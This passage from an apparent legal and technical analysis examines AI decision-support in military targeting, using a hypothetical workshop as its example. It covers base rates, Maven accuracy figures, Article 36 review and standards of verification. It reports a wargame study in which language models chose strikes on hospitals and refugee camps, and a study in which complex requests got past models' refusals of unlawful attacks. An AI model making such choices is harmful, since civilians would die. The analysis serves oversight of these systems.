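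On each turn a nation could take three actions from a list of 30, of which 15 were strikes. Five strikes were on military targets such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or power plant, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets in each run. He also gave each of these targets an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical events, which was 5 for the bridge and 221 for a residential city.

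| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The only significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes, and the region made little consistent difference. Across all three models, the expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. That rise may be the most useful result for a staff that lets a model revise a plan many times, because a single trial at the start would not reveal it.

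The results are a poor guide to how often such a model would recommend an unlawful attack. If all six nations used their three actions on every turn, a run would contain 252 actions, so LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes would be about 1.4 per cent of them. Drinkall acknowledges that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that he had no human players for comparison. The models were also ordinary public versions. The experiment does show that a model can choose a strike on a plainly civilian object when the option is on its list, and that some models do so more often than others.

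Drinkall's study has less bearing on military advantage. He sorted the targets by category in advance, so the bridge counted as dual-use whether an army needed it or had already crossed. Under Article 52(2), whether the bridge is a military objective depends on that circumstance. For later study, he also collected the private reasons the models gave for their choices, but his results cover only the choices, so they don't show whether a model's reasons for expecting an advantage are sound or faithful.

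Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight leading models requests that openly violated the law of armed conflict, and most models refused. More complex requests, with technical language or a demand for code, exposed weaknesses. Refusing to help bomb a hospital is much easier than noticing that destroying one workshop achieves little when a dozen idle ones could replace it. To test whether a model can judge military advantage, researchers could give it pairs of target files that differ only in a fact of that kind and count how often its answer changes.

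### A programmed version of the legal tests

A different approach would write the law into the software, so that the explanation is a list of tests and their results. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose such a framework in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. They designed it for a hypothetical weapon that does all of a commander's work, but they note that a decision aid might need only some of its functions.

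Their framework has two parts. One part, which may use opaque neural networks, lists the possible attacks, predicts the results of each with their probabilities, and gives the results numerical values. The other part applies explicit rules to those values. For proportionality, if *IH* is the incidental harm to civilians and *MA* the military advantage, an attack passes when

*IH* ÷ *MA* ≤ *p*

where *p* is the highest acceptable ratio. A similar rule compares the ratios of different ways to attack. Another rule, for Article 57(3), compares the harm from targets that offer a similar advantage.

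The number for military advantage is based on human judgments. Annotators would read descriptions of possible results and score how far each one satisfies a value such as military advantage or the protection of civilian life. A statistical program would learn from those scores to predict scores for new results. The software would then multiply each predicted score by the probability of that result and add up the products to get an expected advantage.

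Kwik and colleagues argue that this division is legally acceptable because the law sets no rigid standard for assessing advantage and harm, while the tests that use the assessments remain open to inspection. A reviewer could see that the workshop had an advantage of 8, a harm of 2 and a ratio of 0.25, and check the arithmetic. But the 8 itself is disputed, and its explanation would be that a program trained on the annotators' judgements predicted they would have chosen 8. That does not show what the brigade would lose.

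The expected value also doesn't show whether an advantage is certain or unlikely, which matters for the word "definite". Suppose one attack is certain to produce a result worth 8, and another has a one-in-ten chance of a result worth 80 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both have an expected advantage of 8. Even a lawyer who accepts that a larger advantage can make up for a lower likelihood would want to know which attack was under review.

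The proportionality rule also does not check whether the object is a military objective. If the expected harm is zero, the ratio is zero, and any attack with a positive advantage passes, however speculative that advantage is. A separate filter, which removes attacks whose expected advantage falls below a level the commander has set, comes closest to the second half of Article 52(2). But it measures only the size of the advantage, not whether the advantage is "definite", as the article requires.

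The Article 57(3) rule has a simpler fault. As written, it selects target *x* if the two advantages are similar and *x* would cause less harm, and otherwise selects target *y*. So when the advantages differ, it selects *y* even if *y* offers less advantage and causes more harm, and swapping the targets' labels reverses the choice. A programmer could easily fix this, but it shows that an explicit rule can be transparent and still wrong.

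Kwik and colleagues present the framework as exploratory and have not verified it. They would check the opaque part by its statistical accuracy. This makes sense for recognising a vehicle, because a person can look at the vehicle to check the answer. For military advantage, accuracy would mean agreement with the annotators. If the annotators were officers from one army planning one kind of war, the software would consistently reproduce their opinions.

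### Testing the explanation for the workshop

A staff can test an explanation without understanding the model's mathematics. They change one input, run the system again, and check whether the output and the reasons change as they should. They should write down the expected change before each run, since almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards.

| Change | What should happen | What a different result would suggest |
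|---|---|---|
| Remove the intercepted call | The score stays at 0.87. The draft loses the vehicle due back on Friday and relies on fewer sources | The statement about current repairs comes from the old database entry |
| Change the image's date from nine months ago to four years ago | The score for the label stays the same, because the pixels do. Claims about present use become weaker | The draft takes no account of the age of its evidence |
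| Remove the database entry and the map label | The score falls, and "12 a week" disappears | The number has another source, or the model made it up |
| Add a report that the attacker has cancelled the river crossing | The label stays, but the advantage at the crossing disappears | The paragraph on advantage is a stock phrase |
| Change the file's reference number | Nothing of substance changes | Some of the other differences may be random |

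The first two changes mainly test whether the draft reflects its evidence about the building's function. The cancelled crossing is the best test for military advantage because it changes the benefit but leaves the building, its work and its customers unchanged. If the paragraph still cites "a significant advantage before the coming offensive", the staff should delete it.

Copies make this kind of test easy to get wrong. The map label repeats the database entry, so removing only the label from the language model's documents may change nothing in the draft. A reviewer might then conclude that the label had no influence, when the model still had the same information from the database entry. The provenance record shows which items repeat each other, and the staff should remove those items together.

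A language model's drafts vary from run to run, so one run of each version is not enough. Suppose the staff make ten drafts from the original file and ten from the file without the call. If nine of the first ten describe current repairs and only one of the second ten does, the call almost certainly made the difference. If the counts are six and five, the test does not show whether the call mattered. Ten drafts from the original file and ten from each of the five altered files make 60, which would take an hour to read at a minute each.

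No staff could do that for every target on a list of 200. They could run the full test on a sample before an operation starts, and again whenever a vendor changes a model. For a single doubtful target, they could limit the test to two changes, removing the call and cancelling the crossing. The staff should run every test on a separate copy of the data, because a false image date or an invented cancellation could otherwise enter the real target file.

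Passing the test means that the output and the reasons depend on the evidence in the expected way, but not that the evidence is true. The soldier in the call may have been talking about a different workshop, and even a perfectly faithful draft would repeat that mistake.

### Relying on an output nobody can explain

Lawyers disagree about whether a commander may rely on an output that nobody can explain. The best argument for allowing it starts from what soldiers already rely on. Wood observes that anti-radar missiles and close-in missile defences have been in use for decades, and that their users need to know when they work and when they fail but do not need to be engineers. He compares advanced AI systems to animals in combat roles, because a handler can learn to predict a dog's behaviour without a full explanation of it. Wood thinks close training with a particular system does more for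 responsible use than explanations do. In his view, explanations mostly help designers and fault investigators, and may encourage poorly trained users to think they understand the system.

The law offers some support for this position. The duty to verify in Article 57 does not mention explanations. Kwik and Van Engers note that the law does not require perfect accuracy or penalise people who acted rationally and in good faith on reasonable expectations that turned out to be mistaken. If an opaque detector confuses tractors with army trucks less often than a transparent one, insisting on the transparent one could lead to more civilian deaths. *Performance or explainability* (2024), an article published by the Asser Institute, introduces the same researchers' work on how commanders might lawfully balance the two qualities.

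Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US military academy at West Point, makes the opposing case in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). A commander has to make an honest and reasonable judgement on the facts, and can hardly do so without knowing which facts led to the recommendation or how the software weighed them. The same problem affects verification. Sullivan considers military advantage especially difficult because it changes with events and the commander's own goals, and he cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" are possible in assessing it. He also questions the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability, since an opaque model may not be more accurate.

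The ICRC's position is close to Sullivan's but more open to the tools. In its observations on Arthur Holland Michel's report, published with the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, it accepts that commanders may use computer analyses. But it considers that relying solely on one system's output to decide whether an object is a military objective is "unlikely to satisfy" the duty to assess information from all available sources. It says users should be able to understand and challenge an output and check it against another source. Other texts differ on how strict this demand should be. Human Rights Watch adds its own recommendations to calls for explainability in all systems, while an article in the legal journal JUSTICE recommends it "when possible".

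Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "explain". The first is to describe how the model's arithmetic led to the output. Requiring that would rule out most modern image detectors, and it would be a strange demand, since no commander can explain his own analyst's eyesight that way. The second is to give the facts about the target that justify the attack. The duty to verify requires those facts, whether or not the software used them. A commander can therefore act lawfully on an opaque system's suggestion if his staff have established the five propositions by other means.

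A target file is harder to judge when the system's output is itself the evidence. Wood's argument is convincing for identity, because people can test a detector on thousands of known buildings and learn how often it is wrong. It also works for weapons that attack objects such as radars and missiles, where knowing what the object is nearly settles the question of advantage. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false alarms, even if the systems then miss real targets. This reasoning does not apply to an unexplained claim that losing a farm-machinery workshop would help the attacker. Nobody has a collection of past attacks with agreed answers on advantage, so commanders cannot learn from experience when the software is right.

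If an AI system's output gives the workshop a "high military value" without an explanation, analysts therefore have a reason to look for evidence. If they find none, they still have not identified a benefit from striking it. Article 57 can require less checking when there is little time before a strike, but the strike still needs an identified military advantage.

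## What accuracy tests prove about a single target

An armed force can test a detector on buildings whose use it already knows, and most vendors can supply such results. These results measure the software's performance over thousands of buildings, but a validating officer has to decide about one. Estimating how likely the detector is to be right about that building takes some arithmetic, and the answer is often surprising.

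### Precision and the base rate

Suppose the attacker's software searches an area with 50,000 buildings, of which 500 are military workshops. In tests, it found 90 per cent of such workshops and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of all other buildings. It should therefore flag 450 of the workshops and 495 of the other 49,500 buildings, or 945 buildings in total. Its precision, the share of its positive results that are correct, would be 450 ÷ 945, or about 48 per cent, so more than half of the flagged buildings would not be military workshops.

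The cause is the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything the system examines. Only one building in 100 is a military workshop, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of the others can produce more false targets than real ones. If the area had 5,000 military workshops, the same software would reach a precision of 91 per cent. If it had 50, precision would be about 8 per cent. A vendor who tests on pictures in which half the buildings are military workshops would measure a precision of 99 per cent and could honestly quote that figure.

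Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even less useful. The software misclassifies 545 of 50,000 buildings (495 false flags and 50 missed workshops), so it is 98.9 per cent accurate. A program that never flagged anything would miss all 500 workshops and still be 99 per cent accurate.

The term "false positive rate" causes similar confusion. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) defines it as the rate at which a system wrongly classes non-targets as targets, but later uses it for the share of proposed targets that are wrong. In this example, the system wrongly classes 1 per cent of non-targets as targets, while 52 per cent of the targets it proposes are wrong. A directive that limits false positives to 1 per cent has to state which rate it means.

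A staff can raise precision by raising the score at which the software flags a building. Suppose, with a threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.80, the software finds only 60 per cent of the military workshops but wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of other buildings. The list then has 300 military workshops and about 50 mistakes, a precision of 86 per cent, but it misses 200 military workshops. It also leaves out the farm-machinery workshop, which scored 0.87. Wolf treats the choice of threshold as part of the duty to take feasible precautions, since the commander has to weigh the civilians a stricter setting would spare against the targets it would miss. That comparison requires knowing the error rate, so he puts measuring it first.

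### A second check

Suppose analysts look at fresh drone footage of all 945 buildings. They confirm 80 per cent of the real military workshops and mistakenly confirm 5 per cent of the other buildings.

| Stage | Military workshops | Other buildings | Share that are military workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buildings in the area | 500 | 49,500 | 1% |
| Flagged by the software | 450 | 495 | 48% |
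| Also confirmed by an independent check | 360 | about 25 | 94% |
| Also confirmed by a check that uses the same database | 360 | 396 | 48% |

The independent check raises precision to about 94 per cent, at the price of rejecting another 90 real workshops.

The last row assumes that the software flagged the 495 other buildings because old database entries list them as repair shops. If the second check is a program that reads the same entries, it will confirm 80 per cent of those buildings, the same share as for the real repair shops. Precision therefore stays the same, even though the file now contains two systems that agree.

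The 5 per cent figure is therefore valid only if the second check was as good at rejecting the software's mistakes as at rejecting ordinary buildings. A tester can test this by running the second check on buildings the software is known to have wrongly flagged. If the check confirms 40 per cent of them, precision rises only to about 65 per cent.

### From identity to advantage

Suppose the workshop passes both checks and the staff accept 0.94 as the probability that it is a military workshop. If it is, they estimate a 0.8 probability that it is still active. If it is also active, they estimate a 0.6 probability that its loss would affect the brigade before the river crossing. The probability that all three are true is 0.94 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.45.

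Even perfect identification would raise the result only to 0.48. A fresh image that raised the second figure to 0.95 would bring the result to 0.54, and good intelligence on the brigade's other repair shops that raised the third to 0.9 would bring it to 0.68. The effort needed to gain the detector's last few percentage points would be better spent on almost any other part of this file.

The three figures also have different origins. The 0.94 comes from counting test results. A staff could get the 0.8 by counting too, if it checked how many military workshops in old reports were still working months later. But the 0.6 is an officer's opinion about one brigade in one week. Wolf helps to explain the difference by distinguishing features that make an object a lawful target, such as fitters repairing army trucks, from proxies that tend to accompany them, such as wide doors and a large yard. A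 proxy can work well for recognising a repair shop, but not for judging what the brigade will lack next Thursday.

### Why lawyers resist the numbers

Many lawyers would object to writing a probability such as 0.45 in a target file. Article 57 sets no percentage, and any percentage a commander adopted could become a quota. If 90 per cent were enough, the force would have accepted in advance that one in ten buildings on its list may be civilian. Human Rights Watch fears that the standard of civilian protection will gradually fall as armed forces substitute probabilities for legal assessment.

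A single number also combines two kinds of doubt that the law treats differently. The first two figures multiply to 0.75, which leaves one chance in four that the building is not a working military workshop. The third concerns the result of the attack, about which lawyers accept more uncertainty. In another file, the probability might be 98 per cent that the workshop is working for the army and only 46 per cent that its loss would matter in time. The product is again 0.45, but the risk of bombing a civilian business is far smaller.

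Leaving out the numbers does not remove the doubt. An officer who signs each proposition separately may not notice how the doubts compound. Lawyers know this problem from civil trials as the conjunction paradox.

Words are also vaguer than figures. One officer may take "probably active" to mean 55 per cent and another 90 per cent, and five such sentences are harder to combine than five figures. Multiplying the figures is most useful for deciding when to send a file back. A product of 0.45 is a good reason to wait for a new image and to look for the brigade's other repair shops, but even a product of 0.95 would not by itself make the attack lawful.

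### What a sample can show

Staff cannot thoroughly investigate every nomination, so they may check a random sample. Suppose analysts investigate 300 nominations and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the probability of 300 correct results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The staff can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the sample size. One error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

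Whether a 1 per cent error rate is low depends on the number of targets. GZERO Media (2026) relays Manson's reporting that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 targets a day, a 1 per cent error rate would mean 50 wrong targets a day.

The limit also applies only to cases like those in the sample. If 280 of the 300 were tank depots and 20 were farm-machinery workshops, the staff have checked only 20 cases like this one. With no errors in those 20, the error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. The sample has to come from the nominations, too, because the software would have flagged only about six of 300 buildings picked at random from the whole area.

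Finally, analysts can find only the errors in the sample that they are able to detect. If they check 300 nominations against the old database, they may find no errors and learn only that the software copied it correctly. The error rate of about 10 per cent that +972 Magazine reported for Lavender also came from a sample, and it concerned whether men belonged to armed groups, not what attacking them would achieve.

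### Published results for Maven

Armed forces seldom publish accuracy tests. The best-known figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Military Times, Pentagon data in that report showed that human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. According to a syndicated account on Nordot, the object was a tank and the bad conditions were snow.

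A test result for tanks is poor evidence of how well the software recognises repair shops. Neither account gives a false alarm rate, so the figures cannot be used in a calculation like the one above. If 60 per cent was the share of real tanks that the software recognised, its precision could be almost anything, depending on how many tractors it also misidentified as tanks.

Earlier figures have the same weakness. *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (Government Executive, 2017) reports that in field trials in late 2017, Maven's software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and about 80 per cent after little more than a week and several updates. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections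 in Somalia were wrong. That figure measures precision, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm there.

Developers have retrained or replaced the models since these tests, and the current ones are very probably better, but no newer accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public. Officials have talked more about speed. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), reported that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 per cent, according to Defense One (2025). In The Cipher Brief he called the speed of running the models the best measure of the agency's year. On its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA claims "high accuracy" for Maven, which a reviewer cannot use in any calculation. The platform meanwhile has more than 100,000 users,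 according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

Militaries have legitimate reasons to keep a detector's accuracy figures from the public, since an enemy who knew that snow halves its success rate would move in snow. But those reasons do not justify withholding the figures from the officer who validates the target.

### When conditions change

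A test result applies to the conditions in which the model was tested. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, Manson recalls that Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in 2022. American staff gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Their unit tested and updated the software in 90-day cycles, alongside military exercises.

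A force ought to judge software that recommends targets by its results in past exercises, but a model retrained since the last exercise has not been tested in one. Human Rights Watch adds that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

A system's confidence scores can also be wrong. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One about an experimental Air Force tool that reported 90 per cent confidence but was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions. He blamed the training data. To check whether the workshop's score of 0.87 is more reliable, a tester would collect all the buildings scored between, say, 0.85 and 0.90 and count how many really were vehicle repair sites. If about 87 in 100 were, the scores are well calibrated, at least for the conditions tested.

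The enemy deliberately changes the conditions. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are under camouflage. Successful strikes also change the conditions. If the attacker destroys 300 of the 500 military workshops and runs the same software again, it will find 180 of the remaining 200 and still wrongly flag 495 other buildings. Precision falls from 48 to 27 per cent although the software is unchanged. The staff can limit this fall by keeping a list of the buildings that analysts have already rejected.

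### Missing answers and labels from earlier strikes

Testing a detector requires ground truth, meaning correct answers to compare its results with. On a training range, somebody can walk up to a tank and check. For a workshop behind enemy lines, the "correct" answer is usually another analyst's reading of a picture, so the test measures agreement with analysts, who recognised tanks only 84 per cent of the time in the 2024 figures. Troops who later capture a town can inspect its buildings, which gives much better answers, but only for places the army has taken, and perhaps only after the enemy has emptied them.

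An accuracy test that uses past reports as its answer key can miss errors in those reports. MeriTalk (2025) reported that the NGA was starting to train leading commercial models on its own reports. Those reports contain a great deal of expert work, and for many objects no better source of labels exists. But if they included the old entry on the workshop, a model could learn the mistake, and a test scored against the same reports would count it as correct.

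Records of earlier strikes are a worse source of labels. If the force had struck all 945 buildings on the first list and recorded each as "military workshop, destroyed", more than half of those labels would be false. A detector trained on them would learn to classify tractor repair shops as military, and it would do well on a test with other buildings from the same records. The labels are hard to check because the buildings have been destroyed. The records also leave out the buildings that analysts rejected, because nobody struck them, and the detector would need those examples to learn to tell military workshops from civilian ones.

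A strike record shows that someone approved the target. It can serve as a label for testing accuracy only if a later investigation established what the building had been, using evidence other than the original file. Even then, the label covers only identity or function. To learn anything about advantage, the staff would need to know what the enemy could no longer do after the strike and compare that with what the enemy would have done without it.

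### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the Protocol but reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. States rarely publish their reviews.

Lawyers dispute whether a decision-support tool falls under this duty. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for Danish defence officials, lists the question among the pressing legal concerns about such tools. The case against including them begins with the fact that the software injures nobody. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that a false identification by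 an autonomous weapon can lead straight to a lethal attack, whereas one by a support tool does harm only if a person acts on it. Maps and binoculars also help soldiers choose targets, and nobody reviews them as weapons. If the duty covered every program in a headquarters, it would soon become a formality.

The case for inclusion depends on the word "method", which refers to how a force fights. Blanchard and Bruun acknowledge that the distinction between the two kinds of system can become unclear, depending on how a force uses them. Kraus repeats an officer's description of rapidly approving Maven's detections: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who expanded the system's use in support of Ukraine, agreed that it was a weapons system. His description doesn't settle the legal classification, but software that supplies most of a force's targets surely affects how that force fights.

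Deciding by function is more convincing. Software that nominates or ranks targets should go through review, while a program that translates documents need not. A state that rejects the wider reading of Article 36 still needs the same tests, because the duty to verify applies in any case and a commander cannot sensibly rely on a nomination without knowing how often such nominations are wrong.

The speed of testing is a more immediate problem. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that the NGA's process for accrediting companies' image models takes 90 days. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading general-purpose models within 30 days of release. A 90-day test that began on the day of release would end two months after that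 deadline. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing rules not set by statute.

Even a thorough review cannot show that the workshop is a military objective, because reviewers approve a system for a range of uses long before anyone nominates this building. They can set conditions, such as banning use of the detector in snow or requiring a separate source for dual-use objects. These conditions protect people only if the legal department passes them on to those who use the system.

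### Test results that belong in the target file

Trabucco and Larsen recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks for them to meet the legal standard of a reasonable commander. In practice the information has to reach the person who signs, in a form short enough to read. For the workshop, it might look like this:

| Test result | Entry for the workshop |
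|---|---|
| Version | Test on image detector 4.1. Nomination by 4.2, which has no test of its own |
| Objects in the test | 1,200 buildings, including 20 farm-machinery workshops |
| Error rates | Found 90% of military workshops, wrongly flagged 1% of other buildings |
| Precision in this area | 48 of 100 randomly chosen nominations correct, last month |
| Calibration | Of buildings that scored 0.85 to 0.90, 52% correct |
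| Conditions | Summer images, less than three months old |
| Source of the correct answers | Analysts' labels for 1,100 buildings, inspection for 100 |
| Conditions from the legal review | Dual-use objects need a separate source |
| Propositions tested | Identity only |

The table shows that about half of the buildings with scores near 0.87 had been wrongly identified, that the test hardly covered farm-machinery workshops, and that the nine-month-old image of this building falls outside the tested conditions. A reader who saw only the score might feel fairly safe relying on it. The validating officer can also see from the table that the legal review requires another source.

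The language model that drafted the summary should have its own entry. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those questions test what a model states from memory, so the rate may be much lower when a model summarises documents it has been given. The staff's analysts could get a more useful figure by taking 100 drafts from past target files, marking every sentence without a source, and counting the drafts that contain at least one.

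Most of these entries are the same for every target that a given version nominates, so software can copy them into each file without adding time. But the precision figure changes with the area and the stage of the campaign, so somebody has to keep measuring it. Where no result exists, the entry should read "not tested", since a reader may take a blank for an oversight and assume that a test was done.

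## Checking a recommendation and deciding whether the evidence is enough

Test results show a validating officer how often the software is wrong, but he still has to decide whether to approve a particular building as a target, defer the decision until better evidence arrives, or reject it. Article 57 requires him to verify the target but doesn't provide a checklist. Wolf comes close to supplying one by dividing the use of an AI decision-support system into stages, and he argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage.

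### Wolf's stages

He argues that a mistake at any stage can end in an attack on civilians, and that care at one stage cannot make up for carelessness at another. For example, a staff may gather thorough evidence that a factory serves the enemy's army, but the pilots may fly so high to protect themselves that they cannot tell it from similar civilian factories nearby and bomb the wrong one. NATO made a mistake of this sort when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Nobody had judged the embassy to be a military objective, but the planners had mistaken it for a different building.

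In the first stage, legal qualification, people decide which objects or classes of objects the force may lawfully attack. Wolf found few signs that states wanted software to do this. If the thinly sourced reports that Maven evaluates legal grounds are right, that has begun to change. Either way, a lawyer has to check that the class is no wider than the law allows. The class "vehicle repair sites", for example, would include tractor mechanics, so even a perfect detector of such sites would list many civilian businesses.

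In classification, the software proposes that a building belongs to the class, and an analyst confirms or rejects the proposal. Wolf measures the analyst's value by the detection rate, the share of wrong proposals the analyst catches. If 20 of 100 proposals are wrong and the analyst catches five, 15 of the 95 that go forward are still wrong, so the error rate falls only from 20 to about 16 per cent.

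The analyst can check for errors by looking at the proposal and some of the data behind it and judging whether it seems right, which Wolf calls a human plausibility test. He can also check a feature that the software has not used. The second check is usually stronger because new information can contradict the software, while looking again at the same nine-month-old image of the workshop will probably give the same impression. Wolf thinks it unlikely that anyone could retrace every step the software took to reach a result in the time that operations allow.

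The last checks are identification and location. Somebody must confirm that the object the force is about to attack is the one that passed the earlier checks, and that it is at the recorded location. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform classifies and locates the target at the same time. With software, weeks can pass between the two steps, and in that time a person may move house or a clerk may copy a coordinate wrongly.

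### Whether an attack still offers an advantage

Wolf concentrates on targets that lawyers have qualified as a class. Once an object belongs to the class, his remaining stages concern only finding the right one. This suits members of an armed group, whose membership makes them lawful targets, but it suits a workshop badly. Even if a lawyer decides in advance that army repair shops may qualify, nobody can tell at that point whether losing a particular shop will hurt the enemy in the week of the attack.

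The staff therefore need to make a further check on each object. An imagery analyst cannot do this alone, because the answer depends on the attacker's own plans. Someone from operations has to confirm whether the river crossing is still going ahead, and when. Intelligence staff have to establish whether the repairs continue, who else could do them, and how soon the brigade would notice a shortage. The person who approves the target should see these answers and the date of each. Somebody should repeat the check shortly before the strike, when Article 57(2)(b) may require the force to cancel it.

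| Check | What a person must establish | Workshop today |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | The class contains only objects that the force may lawfully attack | Lawyer has narrowed "vehicle repair sites" to "sites that now repair army vehicles" |
| Classification | This building belongs to the class, according to evidence the software did not use | One call, three weeks old, about one soldier's vehicle |
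| Identification and location | The coordinates belong to this building | Nobody has ruled out the haulage firm next door |
| Present advantage | Losing the building would help the attacker now | No current repair rate, no count of the brigade's vehicles, no search for other workshops |

### How certain the decision-maker must be

Wolf asks what probability is enough but gives no figure, and the treaty gives none either. Courts and military manuals describe the required certainty in words, and their tests differ in strictness and scope.

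| Authority | Test | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable commander | Whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have made the decision | General yardstick, used most often for proportionality |
| *Galić* trial judgment, 2003 | No attack on an object if it is unreasonable to believe, on the information available, that it contributes to military action | Criminal trial |
| Israeli Supreme Court, 2006 | "Well based", thoroughly verified information, with a heavy burden on the army | Civilians whom the army accuses of taking part in hostilities |
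| British manual, 2004 | The benefit of the doubt applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of all available sources | Persons |
| American *Law of War Manual*, 2023 | A presumption of protection unless the information available indicates a military objective | Persons and objects |

The reasonable-commander test protects an officer who made a sensible decision that turned out to be wrong, but not one who never looked at the evidence. In its discussion of proportionality, the *Galić* chamber described a reasonably well-informed person who makes reasonable use of the information available. An officer who leaves a relevant report unopened is not making reasonable use of it.

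The test in *Galić* partly reflects the fact that it was a criminal case. The chamber held that to convict someone of attacking civilians, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person could not have believed that the victim was a combatant. This is the point at which a mistake becomes a crime, so officers who use it as their working standard would be aiming only to avoid conviction.

The Israeli judgment is the strictest of the five. The court was reviewing the army's policy of killing suspected militants, and its president, Aharon Barak, wrote that doubt calls for careful verification before an attack. He also required a thorough and independent investigation afterwards. The judgment binds only Israel and concerns people rather than objects, but its reasoning fits the workshop fairly well. Barak demanded strong evidence because the people in question were civilians by default, and a workshop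 that repairs tractors is a civilian object by default too.

The British manual requires less certainty, applying the rule on doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". It adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Its defenders can argue that nearly every decision in war involves some doubt, so a literal reading of the Protocol's phrase "in case of doubt" would prohibit most attacks. But there is no agreed threshold for "substantial" doubt, and the person who judges it is usually the one who wants to attack.

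Until July 2023, the U.S. Defense Department's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Under the revised text, commanders must presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. "Indicates" is weak enough that a commander could treat one old intercepted call as sufficient. Still, the person who proposes the attack now has the burden of showing that the target isn't protected.

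These authorities disagree about how much doubt may remain after a staff has made every feasible check, but they agree that a commander must first use the information he can reasonably get. A drone could get new footage of the workshop within two days, so the difference between "well based" and "substantial doubt" hardly matters yet. It would matter if bad weather kept the drone from filming for a week and the commander had to decide without the footage.

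The amount of checking also varies with the harm a delay would do. Wolf treats a precaution as feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantage it causes, although he warns that this weighing need not follow the proportionality rule. An officer who sees a launcher preparing to fire may have one minute to check, while one considering a repair shop ten days before an operation has time for several checks. Governments can also set a higher standard as policy. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that the target was present before strikes outside areas of active hostilities.

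### Doubt about the advantage

The presumption of civilian use covers only the first half of the definition of a military objective, so it does not directly settle cases where the staff know that the army uses the workshop but doubt that losing it would matter. Resolving this second doubt in favour of attacking would be a mistake in most cases, for reasons that depend on what the commander is unsure about.

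A commander may be unsure of a present fact, such as whether another workshop nearby has the same lifting gear. The duty to verify covers the whole definition of a military objective, so he must find out if he feasibly can. He may also know the facts but be unsure how events will turn out, because the attack could fail or the enemy could improvise. The law allows much more of this second kind of uncertainty, but a lower chance of success reduces the military advantage he may weigh against civilian harm.

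Sometimes the staff cannot name any military advantage. The object then falls outside the definition of a military objective, however sure everyone is about the trucks, and no presumption is needed to decide its status.

The 2023 American wording may be more helpful here than the Protocol's presumption. It protects an object unless the information indicates a *military objective*, which American law, like the Protocol, defines by both contribution and advantage. Read literally, the American presumption therefore covers doubt about either. This is an inference from the text, and American commanders may not apply it that way.

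### Approve, defer or reject

Given the evidence in the table of checks, the officer should defer the decision. He can't approve the target, because nobody has current evidence of the repairs or has looked for alternatives. Rejecting the workshop at once would be lawful but hasty, since two days of footage could settle the most important doubts and the crossing is ten days away.

A deferral needs a deadline and a list of what the staff are waiting for. Otherwise the workshop stays on a list, and somebody who finds it there a month later may assume that a previous officer approved it. Before the footage arrives, the officer can also write down what he would do with each likely result:

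| Evidence after two days | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fitters are working on army vehicles, the brigade needs them for the crossing, and no other shop within reach has lifting gear | Approve as a target until the crossing | Each proposition has current support. Proportionality and the other precautions come next |
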